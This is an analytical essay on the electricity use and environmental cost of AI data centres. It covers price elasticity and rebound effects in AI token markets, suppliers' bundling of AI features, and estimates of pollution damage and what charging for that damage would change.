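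The tests also rest on a standard that not everyone will share. Gujral and colleagues want anyone who proposes more data centres to show that the expansion will reduce total environmental burdens. Almost any growing service would fail, including a hospital that treated twice as many patients with 50% more electricity. Whether AI should have to meet this standard depends on how valuable its uses are, which the tests don't measure.

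The claim that existing research "thoroughly debunks" the idea of cutting carbon emissions while expanding the infrastructure goes too far. Data centres' electricity use was nearly flat from 2010 to 2018, so their operational emissions could have fallen on a grid that was getting cleaner. That period shows that growth in computing doesn't always outpace gains in efficiency, though it doesn't show that the same will happen with AI.

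### The IEA's High Efficiency case

The IEA's 2025 study *Energy and AI* includes a High Efficiency case, in which hardware, software and data-centre buildings improve faster than expected. Data centres would use about 970 TWh in 2035 in this case, compared with about 1,200 TWh in the central case. Even the lower figure is more than double the 415 TWh they used in 2024.

The case assumes that people use the same amount of AI and other digital services as in the central projection, so it estimates what better technology could save if cheaper computing didn't lead people to use more. Google's record suggests that this is a strong assumption. The IEA explored changes in demand in separate cases. In its Headwinds case, slower adoption and supply problems limit data centres' electricity use to about 700 TWh in 2035, while in its Lift-Off case, faster adoption raises it to about 1,700 TWh. That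 difference is more than four times the saving from high efficiency, so the total depends more on how much AI people use than on how efficiently it runs.

Gujral and colleagues object that the lower scenarios don't include any rule that would limit expansion. This is a fair warning against quoting the High Efficiency case as a forecast, but a less fair criticism of the IEA, which was exploring what might happen under different conditions.

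### Why this pattern doesn't identify the cause

Companies under market pressure have very quickly cut the energy used by a typical task, while their total energy use has grown. Within a year, Google eliminated about 97% of the electricity that a Gemini prompt used in May 2024, though no environmental charge forced it to, so most of that electricity was not inherent in answering the prompt. These records don't explain why total use grew, because annual environmental reports don't state what the extra tasks were, who asked for them or whether a smaller model would have been good enough.

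One clue in the records is that Google cut energy per prompt 33-fold in a year, while the grids supplying its data centres became only 6% cleaner. Microsoft's location-based emissions per kilowatt-hour fell by only 19% in five years, from about 400 grams to 325. The theory of unpaid damage predicts this difference, because companies pay for chip time and electricity but for little of the harm from carbon. But engineers can replace a model in weeks, whereas a grid takes decades to rebuild and belongs mostly to others, so some of the difference would probably remain even if companies paid for all their emissions.

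## Why use is growing: prices, new abilities and supplier promotion

Google did roughly 15 times as much computing in 2024 as in 2019, but its reports don't break down the increase by purpose. People may be using more AI because it has become cheaper, because it can do new things, or because suppliers put it where people can hardly avoid it. Use fits the technological explanation when people want the work done and no smaller model can do it, and the incentives explanation when it happens only because a supplier gave the AI away or switched it on. Lower prices can increase both kinds of use.

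### When an efficiency gain raises total energy use

Price elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity people buy rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price of a task moves in proportion to e, the energy it uses, so that a task needing half the energy costs half as much. If the elasticity is ε, the number of tasks is proportional to e^(−ε). Total energy is the number of tasks times the energy each one uses:

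total energy ∝ e^(−ε) × e = e^(1−ε)

If ε is above 1, the exponent is negative, so total energy rises as energy per task falls, which is called the Jevons paradox. If ε is below 1, total energy falls, but by less than it would if use stayed the same.

A tenfold efficiency gain cuts e, the energy per unit of use, to one-tenth. With an elasticity of 1.1, total energy is multiplied by 0.1^(−0.1) ≈ 1.26, a rise of 26%. With an elasticity of 0.78, it is multiplied by 0.1^0.22 ≈ 0.60, a fall of 40%. If use had stayed constant, total energy would have fallen by 90%, so at the lower elasticity extra use cancels more than half of the saving.

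The effect is much weaker if electricity is a small part of the price. By Ho and colleagues' figures, electricity is about 9% of the cost of buying an H100 and running it for five years. Suppose a new chip costs the same and works at the same speed but uses a tenth of the electricity. The cost of a task then falls by only about 8%. Even with an elasticity of 1.1, use rises by about 10%, and total energy use falls by 89%. The elasticity would have to exceed about 27 for total energy use to rise.

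| Elasticity | Change in total energy if the price falls in step with energy | Change if electricity is 9% of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −87% | −90% |
| 0.78 | −40% | −89% |
| 1.1 | +26% | −89% |
| 2 | +900% | −88% |

Which column applies depends on how engineers save the energy. A chip that draws less power reduces only the electricity bill, whereas a method that needs less calculation also saves chip time, which cuts the whole cost. Most of the reduction in energy per Gemini prompt came from better models, which generally save chip time too. The efficiency gains that companies pursue hardest are therefore also the most likely to increase use.

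For lower running costs to cause a rebound in use, companies must also pass the saving on to customers. In July 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models more efficient to run, then cut the price of the smallest, Luna, by 80% and of the mid-range one, Terra, by 20%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes the cuts as passing on the efficiency gains. The largest model, Sol, became faster but no cheaper. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models and from customers who had become more interested in price. With less competition, OpenAI might have kept more of the saving as profit, and the rebound would have been smaller.

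### How much buyers respond to prices

Most public evidence on elasticity comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy tokens from hundreds of models through one connection. Several companies often host the same open-source model at different prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares these hosts, which keeps the quality of the model constant. In 32,539 daily observations, a host whose price was 1% lower sold about 1.1% more tokens (95% confidence interval: about 0.7% to 1.5%).

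Much of a host's extra business comes from other hosts, so an elasticity just above 1 for a single host does not by itself show a Jevons paradox. In an invented example, five hosts each sell 100 million tokens a day. One cuts its price by 10% and sells 111 million, taking 9 million from the other four. Its own elasticity is about 1.1. Total sales rise by only 2 million, or 0.4%, while the average price falls by about 2%, so the whole market's elasticity is about 0.2.

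Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. Part of the measured response to prices may not reflect buyers' decisions, because OpenRouter's software often chooses the host, partly on price.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at New York University, studied 27 weeks of sales up to February 2026. Prices of individual models hardly changed, so Lisk grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and value tiers and used each tier's average price. That average can change just because customers switch models within a tier, which Lisk tried to correct for statistically.

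Lisk also had to assume the size of the potential market, including people who bought elsewhere or not at all. If it was twice OpenRouter's sales, the average elasticity was 0.78, and a tenfold efficiency gain appears to lower total energy use by 40%. If it was one and a half times those sales, the elasticity was 1.10, and the same gain appears to raise energy use by about a quarter. It isn't possible to tell from the data which assumption is right.

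These figures again describe what happens when the price of one group of models changes and other prices stay the same. If every price fell by 10%, Lisk's preferred equation would give an increase in total use of only about 1%. I would not rely on that number, since it also depends on the assumed market size, but it shows how much the elasticity of one product can differ from that of the whole market.

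*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also finds that total demand responds weakly to price. Businesses keep using expensive models for important work because code that saves a developer an hour is worth far more than a few dollars of tokens. Hobbyists and some automated systems are more sensitive to cost. Some very cheap, fast models attracted so many new tasks that total token use rose, which is some evidence for a Jevons effect in that part of the market.

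These are all short-run results. A company may need months to decide whether to rebuild a process around cheaper AI, so a study of daily or weekly sales can miss most of the company's response. The results also come from developers who pay per token. People with a flat monthly subscription pay nothing extra for another prompt, so a fall in token prices affects them only if the supplier raises their limits or lowers the subscription price.

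### A discount that continued to raise use after it ended

From 27 July 2026, OpenRouter offered OpenAI's Luna and Terra models at half price for 19 days. OpenAI also cut their prices on 30 July, so for most of that time Luna cost 90% less than before and Terra 60% less. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily token use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. Use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose by 11%.

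At those discounts, customers spent roughly 1.4 times as much on Luna as before and 2.2 times as much on Terra. The implied elasticities are about 1.1 and 1.9. But the company launched all three models on 9 July, so the comparison period covers their first weeks on sale, when customers were still trying them out. Some of the rise would probably have happened at full price, although Sol's small increase suggests the discounts caused most of it.

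The discount didn't increase total use on OpenRouter nearly as much as it increased Luna's. Luna and Terra went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on the platform. About three-quarters of that gain came from other companies' share and the rest from other OpenAI models. If every extra Luna token replaced one from another model, total use would not grow at all, however much Luna's use rose.

Shares can't be used to separate new tokens from those that customers switched from other models. Total use did grow, because other companies' models handled slightly more tokens even as they lost share. But it was already growing before the discount, with OpenRouter's weekly tokens tripling over 27 weeks in Lisk's data, or about 4% a week. Rival models might therefore have grown faster without the discount. In a thread posted on 28 August, OpenRouter attributed most of the increase to a combination of new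 tokens and business taken from competitors, but didn't say how much came from each.

The two models' prices doubled when OpenRouter's discount ended, although OpenAI's own price cuts remained. Over the next six days, average daily use of the models was 1.38 times what it had been during the discount, which is hard to explain by price alone. Only 32% of the discount's customers were still using them, so a few large customers must have greatly increased their use.

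Those customers may have tested the models during the discount and then started using them for real work. If so, a temporary promotion can have a lasting effect on demand. But six days is a short time to judge by, and some large customers might have adopted the models around then anyway.

### Why tokens are not energy

Tokens are a convenient measure of use, but electricity use doesn't necessarily rise at a similar rate. After the July price cuts, a million output tokens cost $1.20 from Luna and $12 from Terra. Prices include profit, so Luna doesn't necessarily use a tenth of the energy, but a small, fast model very probably uses much less per token than a larger one.

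If a customer moves a job from a large model to a small one that uses a fifth of the energy per token, and then triples the number of tokens used, energy use still falls by 40%.

Some kinds of token also take more computation than others. A chip can read a long prompt in one pass but has to produce an answer one token at a time. Cached prompt tokens need even less computation. OpenRouter's headline totals add prompt and output tokens together, so they can rise quickly when programs start sending longer documents, even if the number and length of answers stay the same. A study of energy demand would need the model, the token type and the batch size, and companies rarely publish these together.

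### Redesigning software to use more tokens

Short-run estimates might also miss a large response that comes from changes to software. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, argue that when tokens get cheaper, developers run their programs more often and also redesign them to reason for longer, remember more and use more tools. They call the result a "structural Jevons paradox", in which falling prices raise both the number of tasks and the tokens used per task.

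In the model, a developer chooses how complex to make its software. Each addition improves the results less than the last but uses as many tokens. The developer stops adding complexity when the next addition is no longer worth the price of its tokens, so cheaper tokens lead to more complex software.

An invented example shows how sharp the change can be. A company earns $1 for each bug it fixes automatically. A simple program uses 10,000 tokens per bug and succeeds 60% of the time. One that plans, tests its work and tries again uses 100,000 tokens per bug and succeeds 80% of the time.

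At $10 per million tokens:

simple program: $0.60 − $0.10 = $0.50 profit per bug

complex program: $0.80 − $1.00 = −$0.20

At $1 per million tokens:

simple program: $0.60 − $0.01 = $0.59

complex program: $0.80 − $0.10 = $0.70

After a tenfold fall in price, the company switches to the complex program, which uses ten times as many tokens per bug. If energy per token also fell tenfold, each bug takes as much energy as before. Total energy use then rises if the company sends more bugs to the program.

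The company switches designs at about $2.20 per million tokens. A cut from $2.50 to $2 therefore multiplies its token use by ten, while a cut from $10 to $3 or from $2 to $1 doesn't change its design. Total use across thousands of companies with different thresholds would respond more smoothly. But an elasticity estimated from small price changes over a few weeks, before developers have rewritten their software, could be far too low.

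Zhang and Zhang go further and claim that the response is "super-elastic" under general conditions, so that efficiency gains raise total computing. They derive this from theory, and their simulation isn't independent evidence because it uses the same assumptions. In the bug-fixing example, the effect would disappear if the complex program fixed only 61% of bugs, because the extra tokens would cost more than they earned even at $1 per million.

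Zhang and Zhang tested part of the idea in a later version of their paper, retitled *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They used tokens per request as a rough measure of complexity and compared models sold at different prices. The results were inconclusive. One method suggested that a 10% lower price went with about 1% more tokens per request, and another suggested about 2% fewer. They set this response to zero for the rest of their calculations, far below a super-elastic response.

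Low prices may still encourage more complex requests. The comparison may have failed to show this because developers give complicated jobs to more capable models, which usually cost more. Tokens per request from coding agents on OpenRouter did rise from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the price of a given level of capability fell. But models also became better at long programming jobs over those months, so developers might have moved to longer requests even if prices had stayed the same.

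### New abilities at the same price

When a model can do a job that no earlier model could, people may start buying tokens for that job even if the price hasn't fallen. Economists call this a shift in demand and distinguish it from growth along an existing demand curve, which happens when the price falls. The distinction matters for policy because raising the price back to its old level would undo growth along the curve but only part of the growth from a shift.

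Average prices suggest that new abilities have been very important to the growth in use. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of around 1,000 in two years. Yet the average price that buyers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, at about $1 per million prompt tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Buyers took most of the improvement as better answers rather than lower prices, as the median token came from a much more capable model, with an index score that rose from 0.30 to 0.44 over the year.

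In data from February 2024 to October 2026, Zhang and Zhang found that the list price of a paid model changed in only 3.5% of weeks. Companies mainly competed by releasing better models. Anthropic, for instance, charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A leading model typically lost more than 90% of its market share within a year, mostly to newer models from rivals.

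A rough estimate from Lisk's figures suggests that ordinary price cuts can explain little of the growth. Token use tripled in 27 weeks. For price cuts alone to cause this, the average price would have had to fall in that time by 64% with an elasticity of 1.1, or by 76% with an elasticity of 0.78. Zhang and Zhang estimate that the average price buyers paid fell by only 17% a year.

A good objection to this calculation is that a better model at the same price can lower the price of a finished job, because it may make fewer mistakes and need less supervision. Zhang and Zhang calculate that the price of a fixed level of capability and speed fell by 71% a year, or about 46% in half a year. Even if buyers treated that whole improvement as a lower price, the elasticity would have to be about 1.8 to explain why token use tripled. That is above nearly all the estimates, so either the long-run response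 is stronger than the short-run one or much of the growth has other causes, such as new customers joining OpenRouter.

The types of work that use the most tokens also support the explanation based on new abilities. In Zhang and Zhang's data, programming accounts for about half of the tokens that OpenRouter assigns to a category, and translation for less than 1%. Older models could already translate, and translation cost only about $0.17 per million prompt tokens in late 2025. If low prices alone were driving growth, translation should have grown enormously too. Programmers use more capable models on average than people in any other category, and new models replace old ones fastest in programming. Still, OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and people who want a translation may well use a free website instead.

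Releasing a better model rarely causes a visible jump in total use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. In Demirer and colleagues' data, only one major release, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, coincided with an unusual rise in total tokens. Developers may need time to build products around a new ability, which would spread its effect over many months and make it hard to separate from the general trend.

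Growth from new abilities at first fits the claim that the footprint is inherent in today's methods, because no smaller model could do the new work when it became possible. A year later, a much cheaper model can often do the same work, so companies that haven't switched are using some energy they could avoid.

### Whether buyers choose only what they need

OpenRouter's customers pay for every token and can easily compare models, and most of them don't buy the most capable one. In December 2025 the most capable model scored above 0.7 on Demirer and colleagues' index, while 90% of tokens came from models at or below about 0.6. For many uses, buyers apparently didn't think the extra ability was worth its price. This is evidence that competition doesn't always push the largest model into every task, and the push seems weak where customers choose the model and pay for it directly.

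Individual companies, however, rarely match the model to the task. Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that sold mostly OpenAI's models at the time. Slightly more than half of the firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their requests to a single model. Some may have had only one kind of task, but many probably had easy requests that a smaller model could have answered.

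Before a company can save anything by switching to a smaller model that suits its task, it has to test the model on its own work and adapt its software. For a small customer, that staff time may cost more than the tokens. Some of the electricity that right-sizing could save is therefore still used because staff time is expensive, not because of pressure from rivals or a limit of the technology.

Users who don't pay have even less reason to choose a smaller model. Zhang and Zhang's illustrative accounts for 2025 imply that OpenAI spent about $3.5 billion on inference for free users. Suppliers can have sound commercial reasons to offer free use, such as winning future subscribers. But with no price to discourage them, free users may send a prompt that is worth a tenth of a cent to them and costs the supplier half a cent to answer.

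### AI features that suppliers switch on

Some AI use begins without a request from the user. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) documents how technology companies have redesigned familiar interfaces to promote AI. The two main strategies it identifies are giving AI features space at the expense of existing functions and describing AI in ways that make it harder to refuse. The study compares these methods with deceptive design patterns, which steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. These examples show that the practices exist, but not how much extra use or electricity results.

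Suppliers also bundle AI into products that customers already buy. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft over changes to its office software subscriptions. Microsoft had added its AI assistant, Copilot, and raised the yearly price of a personal plan from A$109 to A$159. The regulator alleged that Microsoft led about 2.7 million customers to believe they had to accept the new plan or cancel, and hid a cheaper plan without Copilot until they began to cancel. Microsoft later apologized and offered refunds.

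Sales of Copilot as a separate product suggest that many employers would not have bought it on its own. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats for the business version, about 3% of the more than 450 million seats for its commercial office software. The low share may partly reflect the price, around $30 a month at launch, and how slowly large organizations buy software, so it doesn't show that employers with the other 97% of seats would refuse Copilot if it cost less.

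Bundling AI features into existing products increases electricity use only if people use the features or they run automatically. An unused Copilot button needs almost no computing, but a search engine's default AI answer has to be generated before the user can decide whether to read it.

The Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found AI summaries on about 18% of their Google searches. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15% for pages without one. They may have clicked less because the summary had answered their question. But searches that produce summaries also tend to differ from those that don't, so the comparison can't show how people would have behaved without the summary.

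These default answers probably account for only a small part of Google's electricity use. Google said in 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year. If every one of them produced an AI answer, and each answer took 0.24 Wh, as Google reports for a median Gemini prompt, the total would be:

5 trillion × 0.24 Wh = 1.2 TWh a year

That is about 3% of the electricity Google's data centres used in 2025, and about a tenth of the increase in their use that year. If answers appeared on 18% of searches, the total would be about 0.2 TWh. Longer answers or larger models would raise these figures, but search summaries that users didn't ask for could hardly explain most of the growth on their own. Automatic features that process video or run agents could use far more per user, but there is no comparable public count of them.

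### The suppliers' reply

Suppliers can argue that defaults help people discover useful tools. Few people asked for spell-checking before word processors included it, and many would now miss it. Google reported in 2025 that AI answers had increased use of its search engine by more than 10% for the kinds of query that show them, in large markets such as the United States and India. This may mean that people like the answers, but people also search more when a poor answer makes them rephrase a question, and Google published too little detail to rule this out.

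The reply is much stronger for tokens that customers buy. Businesses on OpenRouter use expensive models heavily although they could easily switch to cheaper ones, and the largest Luna and Terra customers increased their use after the price doubled. These buyers could have left, so their choices are good evidence that the work was worth its price to them.

A supplier could test demand for a default feature by asking new users whether to turn it on, with neither answer preselected, and comparing their use with that of people who had it on from the start. Companies routinely run similar experiments on small design choices such as button color, so technical difficulty doesn't explain the lack of published results.

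*Expert Assessment* (2025) sides with the critics, saying that market pressures strongly influence AI's rebound effects. It bases this on Luccioni and colleagues' argument, not on a new measurement. Zhang and Zhang's later paper supports the suppliers on one important point. When a company improves its model, it takes profit from rivals, which encourages more investment than society needs. But buyers also gain benefits they don't pay for, which encourages too little investment. Zhang and Zhang estimate that the first effect is about three-quarters as large as the second, so the race between developers produces slightly less investment than would be best for companies and their customers together.

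This estimate depends on how companies set prices, although the second effect remained larger in nearly all of the cases tested. It challenges the view that competition between AI companies is mostly wasteful duplication. But it includes only profits, buyers' benefits and the cost of computing. It leaves out harm to people who live near power plants, and including that harm would reduce the amount of investment that is best for society.

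## What the unpaid damage is worth, and what charging for it would change

*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates that electricity for data centres in the United States caused about $25 billion of damage in 2025 through air pollution and greenhouse gases. Muller, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. We can use a figure like this to estimate how Pigou's remedy, a charge equal to the damage, would affect AI.

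### How Muller calculates the damage

Muller starts with a commercial database of about 2,800 operating data centres, which lists the power of each centre's computing equipment and its PUE. Centres rarely run at full capacity, so Muller assumes an average load of 55%. For an invented centre with 40 megawatts of equipment and a PUE of 1.25, the calculation is:

40 MW × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × 0.55 ≈ 241,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year

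All the centres together used 251 TWh, or 5 to 6% of the electricity generated in the country. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) estimates 230 TWh at a load of 67% from a different database, so 251 TWh seems about right.

Muller estimates each data centre's emissions by multiplying its electricity use by the region's average pollution rate. That rate is the pollution from all power plants in the region divided by all the electricity generated there, including nuclear, wind and solar power.

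A model called AP4 then estimates how the pollution changes the air in each county. It concentrates on PM2.5, particles small enough to get deep into the lungs and even the bloodstream. Power plants emit some of these particles directly, and others form in the air from gases such as sulphur dioxide. AP4 calculates deaths as follows:

extra deaths = population × normal death rate × (1 − e^(−β × added PM2.5))

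The constant β comes from long-term health studies and measures how fast the risk of death rises with pollution. Suppose a county normally has 10,000 deaths a year, and data centres add 0.05 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre of air. If an increase of 10 micrograms raises death rates by 6%, the formula gives about three extra deaths a year.

Muller values each death at about $10 million, a figure known as the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate the figure from surveys and from the extra wages people get for dangerous jobs. Muller uses the same value for people of every age and income.

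Muller values greenhouse gas emissions at the social cost of carbon, the present value of all the future harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The main estimate uses $190 per ton, from a 2023 report by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

Greenhouse gases account for $20.0 billion of the damage and local air pollution for $4.6 billion. Muller puts the average damage at $101 per MWh, although dividing the total damage by the total electricity gives $98. The average commercial price of electricity was $134 per MWh. If data centres also paid for this damage, their electricity would cost about 75% more.

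The damage from a single AI task is still tiny. At $101 of damage per MWh, a million Gemini prompts of 0.24 Wh each cause about $24, and a 50 Wh agent task causes about half a cent.

### Differences between states

Damage per MWh varies widely, mainly because some states' grids burn much more coal and gas than others.

| State | Electricity used (TWh) | Damage ($ billion) | Damage per MWh | Commercial price per MWh |
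|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 46.4 | 4.3 | $92 | $95 |
| Texas | 36.2 | 3.2 | $89 | $86 |
| Ohio | 13.5 | 1.7 | $129 | $116 |
| Iowa | 9.5 | 1.4 | $152 | $110 |
| Oregon | 18.2 | 1.2 | $66 | $106 |
| All states | 251 | 24.6 | $101 | $134 |

Virginia and Texas account for 30% of the total damage. In six of the ten states with the most damage, the damage per MWh is higher than the price of electricity. Muller suggests that cheap electricity helps explain why companies build in Virginia and Texas, where prices are about 30% below the national average.

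Some of this damage is unrelated to AI. The database includes 121 cryptocurrency mines, which used 51 TWh and caused $5.2 billion of the damage. Without them, the total would be about $19.5 billion.

### What the estimate depends on

The value assigned to carbon affects the result more than anything else. At $50 per ton, an earlier US government estimate, the total falls to $9.9 billion, or $40 per MWh. The right value depends on how much harm warming will do over centuries and how much weight to give people who aren't born yet, so better measurements at data centres won't settle it.

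The top of Muller's range, about $33 billion, assumes that data centres run at 75% of capacity. Assuming instead that PM2.5 is deadlier gives $31 billion. Muller changes one assumption at a time, so the range doesn't cover cases where several are wrong together. If both higher assumptions were right, the damage would be about $42 billion.

Muller's use of average emissions is a more technical problem. Suppose half of a region's electricity comes from nuclear plants that always run at full power, and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The average is 200 grams. But if a new data centre opens, only the gas plants can produce more, so its electricity adds 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. Economists call this the marginal rate, and it is the better one for judging how much an extra data centre adds to emissions.

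Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues cite Muller's study as an example of using marginal rates, but Muller's formula gives an average. Their own analysis does use marginal rates, which range from 0.41 to 0.67 tons of carbon dioxide per MWh across US regions. Muller's totals imply 0.42, near the bottom of that range. Their marginal damage from local air pollution, however, is $4 to $17 per MWh, below Muller's $18. Using the middle region on each measure and $190 per ton of carbon dioxide, the total is about $114 per MWh, only moderately higher than Muller's figure.

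Even marginal rates describe only the power plants that exist now, but over several years demand from data centres also affects which plants companies build. Spencer and colleagues report that data-centre companies have signed contracts for renewable power equivalent to almost half the sector's consumption worldwide. Where a contract led to a wind farm that no one would otherwise have built, Muller's method overstates the damage from the company that signed it, because it gives that company the same emission rate as everyone else in the region.

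The method also leaves out some harm, including pollution from generators and gas turbines at the data centres themselves and from making the hardware.

### Other estimates

*Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) reports that 403 of the largest US data centres used 82 TWh of electricity and caused 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between May 2024 and April 2025. The figures come from a Harvard University study published in November 2026. These emissions equal 0.31 tonnes per MWh, about a quarter less than Muller's figures imply.

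An earlier Harvard study, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), attributed 105 million tonnes to 2,132 data centres that used a little over 4% of the country's electricity. That is roughly 0.6 tonnes per MWh, about twice the rate in the newer study, although Francesca Dominici worked on both. Muller's rate falls between the two.

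Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed method to estimate health damage in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*. They modelled which power plants would run to meet the demand and how the pollution would react and spread in the atmosphere. They estimate that data centres' grid electricity in 2023 caused 513 deaths from PM2.5 and 137 from ozone. At $10 million per death, the damage comes to $6.5 billion, more than Muller finds for 2025, even though data centres used less electricity in 2023. One likely reason is that extra demand in the Midwest increases the output of coal plants.

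*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first titled *The Unpaid Toll*, projects that if data centres grow quickly, their health costs will exceed $20 billion in 2028, including those of about 1,300 deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. EESI's *Data Centers Are Hotbeds of Health Risks* gives a similar figure for 2028 and $6 billion for 2023.

The table shows these results as damage per MWh, at $190 per ton of carbon. I divided the 2023 health estimates by 176 TWh, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figure for data centres' consumption, as cited by Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues.

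| Estimate | Carbon damage per MWh | Health damage per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Muller | $80 | $18 |
| Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, by region | $78–127 | $4–17 |
| Harvard study of 2026 | $60 | not estimated |
| Chen and colleagues | not estimated | about $37 |
| EESI's figure for 2023 | not estimated | about $34 |

In percentage terms, the health estimates differ much more than the carbon estimates. But health is the smaller part of the damage, so even doubling Muller's health estimate would raise the total by less than a fifth.

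The blogger Andy Masley argues that *The Unpaid Toll* is easy to misread and that data centres probably won't become a significant air-pollution problem nationally. In the figures Masley uses, outdoor air pollution kills about 83,000 Americans a year, so the 1,300 deaths projected for 2028 would equal about 1.6% of that number. Masley accepts that data centres can do serious harm locally, as when xAI ran dozens of gas turbines near homes in South Memphis. Masley deliberately leaves out climate change, which accounts for 80% of Muller's total.

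Masley is particularly surprised by the paper's estimate that backup diesel generators at data centres in Northern Virginia do $220 million to $300 million of harm, some of it as far away as Long Island. The figure depends heavily on how often the generators run. Blue Virginia (2026), a political blog, reports that data centres produce a very small but growing share of the region's most harmful emissions, though their permits allow them to emit far more. The permits set annual limits, so they wouldn't stop all the generators from running on the same hot day in a grid emergency. Even the higher estimate would add only about 7% to Muller's total for Virginia.

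### How much of the damage comes from AI

Muller assumes that AI uses 15% of data centres' electricity, which gives 38 TWh and $3.7 billion of damage. That share, from a 2025 report, now looks too low. If that was the share in 2024, applying the IEA's growth rates for 2025 (50% for AI-focused centres and 17% for all centres) would raise it to about 19%, and the damage to $4.7 billion.

AI-focused data centres used 155 of the 485 TWh that data centres consumed worldwide in 2025, or 32%. Applying that share to Muller's totals gives 80 TWh of electricity and $7.9 billion in damage. Excluding cryptocurrency mines before applying the share lowers the damage to $6.2 billion. These figures are rough because the IEA defines AI-focused centres loosely and the US share may be above the world average.

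*Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini et al., 2025) estimates that deploying AI servers across the United States could add 24 to 44 million tonnes of emissions a year. At $190 per tonne, those emissions would cause $4.6 billion to $8.4 billion in damage, not counting any harm from air pollution. Damage of $6 billion to $8 billion for 2025 therefore seems more plausible than $3.7 billion. If AI's electricity use triples by 2030, as the IEA projects for AI-focused data centres, the damage will triple too unless the power gets cleaner.

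### What a full charge would do to the cost of computing

Spencer and colleagues put the cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre, including its computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Take $45,000 and spread it over five years. At the average commercial price, and with the centre running at full load, the yearly costs per kilowatt are:

capital: $45,000 ÷ 5 = $9,000

electricity: 8,760 kWh × $0.134 ≈ $1,170

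damage charge: 8,760 kWh × $0.101 ≈ $885

The charge raises the cost of electricity by 75% but the total cost by only about 9%. If companies pass all of this on to customers and the price elasticity is around 1, use falls by 8 or 9%. It would probably fall less in the short run, since the elasticity of the whole market seems to be lower. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew fast enough in 2025 to make up for a 9% fall in under three months.

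The result depends on the assumptions as follows.

| Change to the example | Electricity's share of cost before the charge | Rise in total cost from the charge |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12% | 9% |
| Equipment lasts 3 years | 7% | 5% |
| Equipment lasts 8 years | 17% | 13% |
| Centre runs at 55% load | 7% | 5% |
| Electricity costs $70 per MWh | 6% | 9% |
| Carbon valued at $50 per ton | 12% | 3% |
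| Iowa's price and damage | 10% | 13% |

AI companies rarely publish electricity's share of their costs, but Ho and colleagues' figures for the H100 provide a separate check. In those figures, electricity is about 9% of the cost. The full damage charge would come to about $3,100 per chip over five years, again raising the total cost by about 9%. Including staff, research and a return for investors would make electricity's share smaller still. The share would be larger for a company that used cheaper chips or kept them longer, and a charge would reduce that company's computing more.

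So making companies pay for the damage would not, by itself, make AI much smaller. If companies responded only by computing less, more than 90% of the damage would continue. This is because the hardware is expensive, and it is true whether or not the extra computing is necessary.

### Cleaner power

A charge on pollution would have a much stronger effect on the choice of power supply. A company charged $101 per MWh for the damage would save money by buying pollution-free electricity as long as it cost less than $101 per MWh extra, which is a very large premium in the electricity business.

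Suppose the charge cut computing by 8% and persuaded companies to get half of their remaining power from new clean plants. Damage would fall by 54%, mostly because of the cleaner power. This split is invented but technically plausible. *Data Center Power Play* (Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Union of Concerned Scientists, concludes that the United States can meet data centres' demand mainly with clean energy while phasing down fossil fuels, and that the climate and health benefits far outweigh the costs. The group campaigns for clean energy, so its optimism about the costs deserves some caution.

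Delay may matter more to a company than the charge. In the worked example, the charge comes to about $4,400 per kilowatt over five years. Computers that sit idle for lack of power lose $750 in value per kilowatt each month. If clean power would arrive more than about six months later than gas, a company with computers ready to run might prefer to burn gas and pay the full charge.

Spencer and colleagues doubt that on-site gas is reliably faster, because turbines are scarce and developers need to build 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. A company could also start with gas and switch to clean power later, and the charge would give it a good reason to do so.

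The charge would also need to cover other electricity users. If only data centres had to pay, they could sign contracts with existing dams and nuclear plants, leaving other customers with more of the power from coal and gas. This would lower the data centres' official emissions without reducing air pollution.

### Moving data centres

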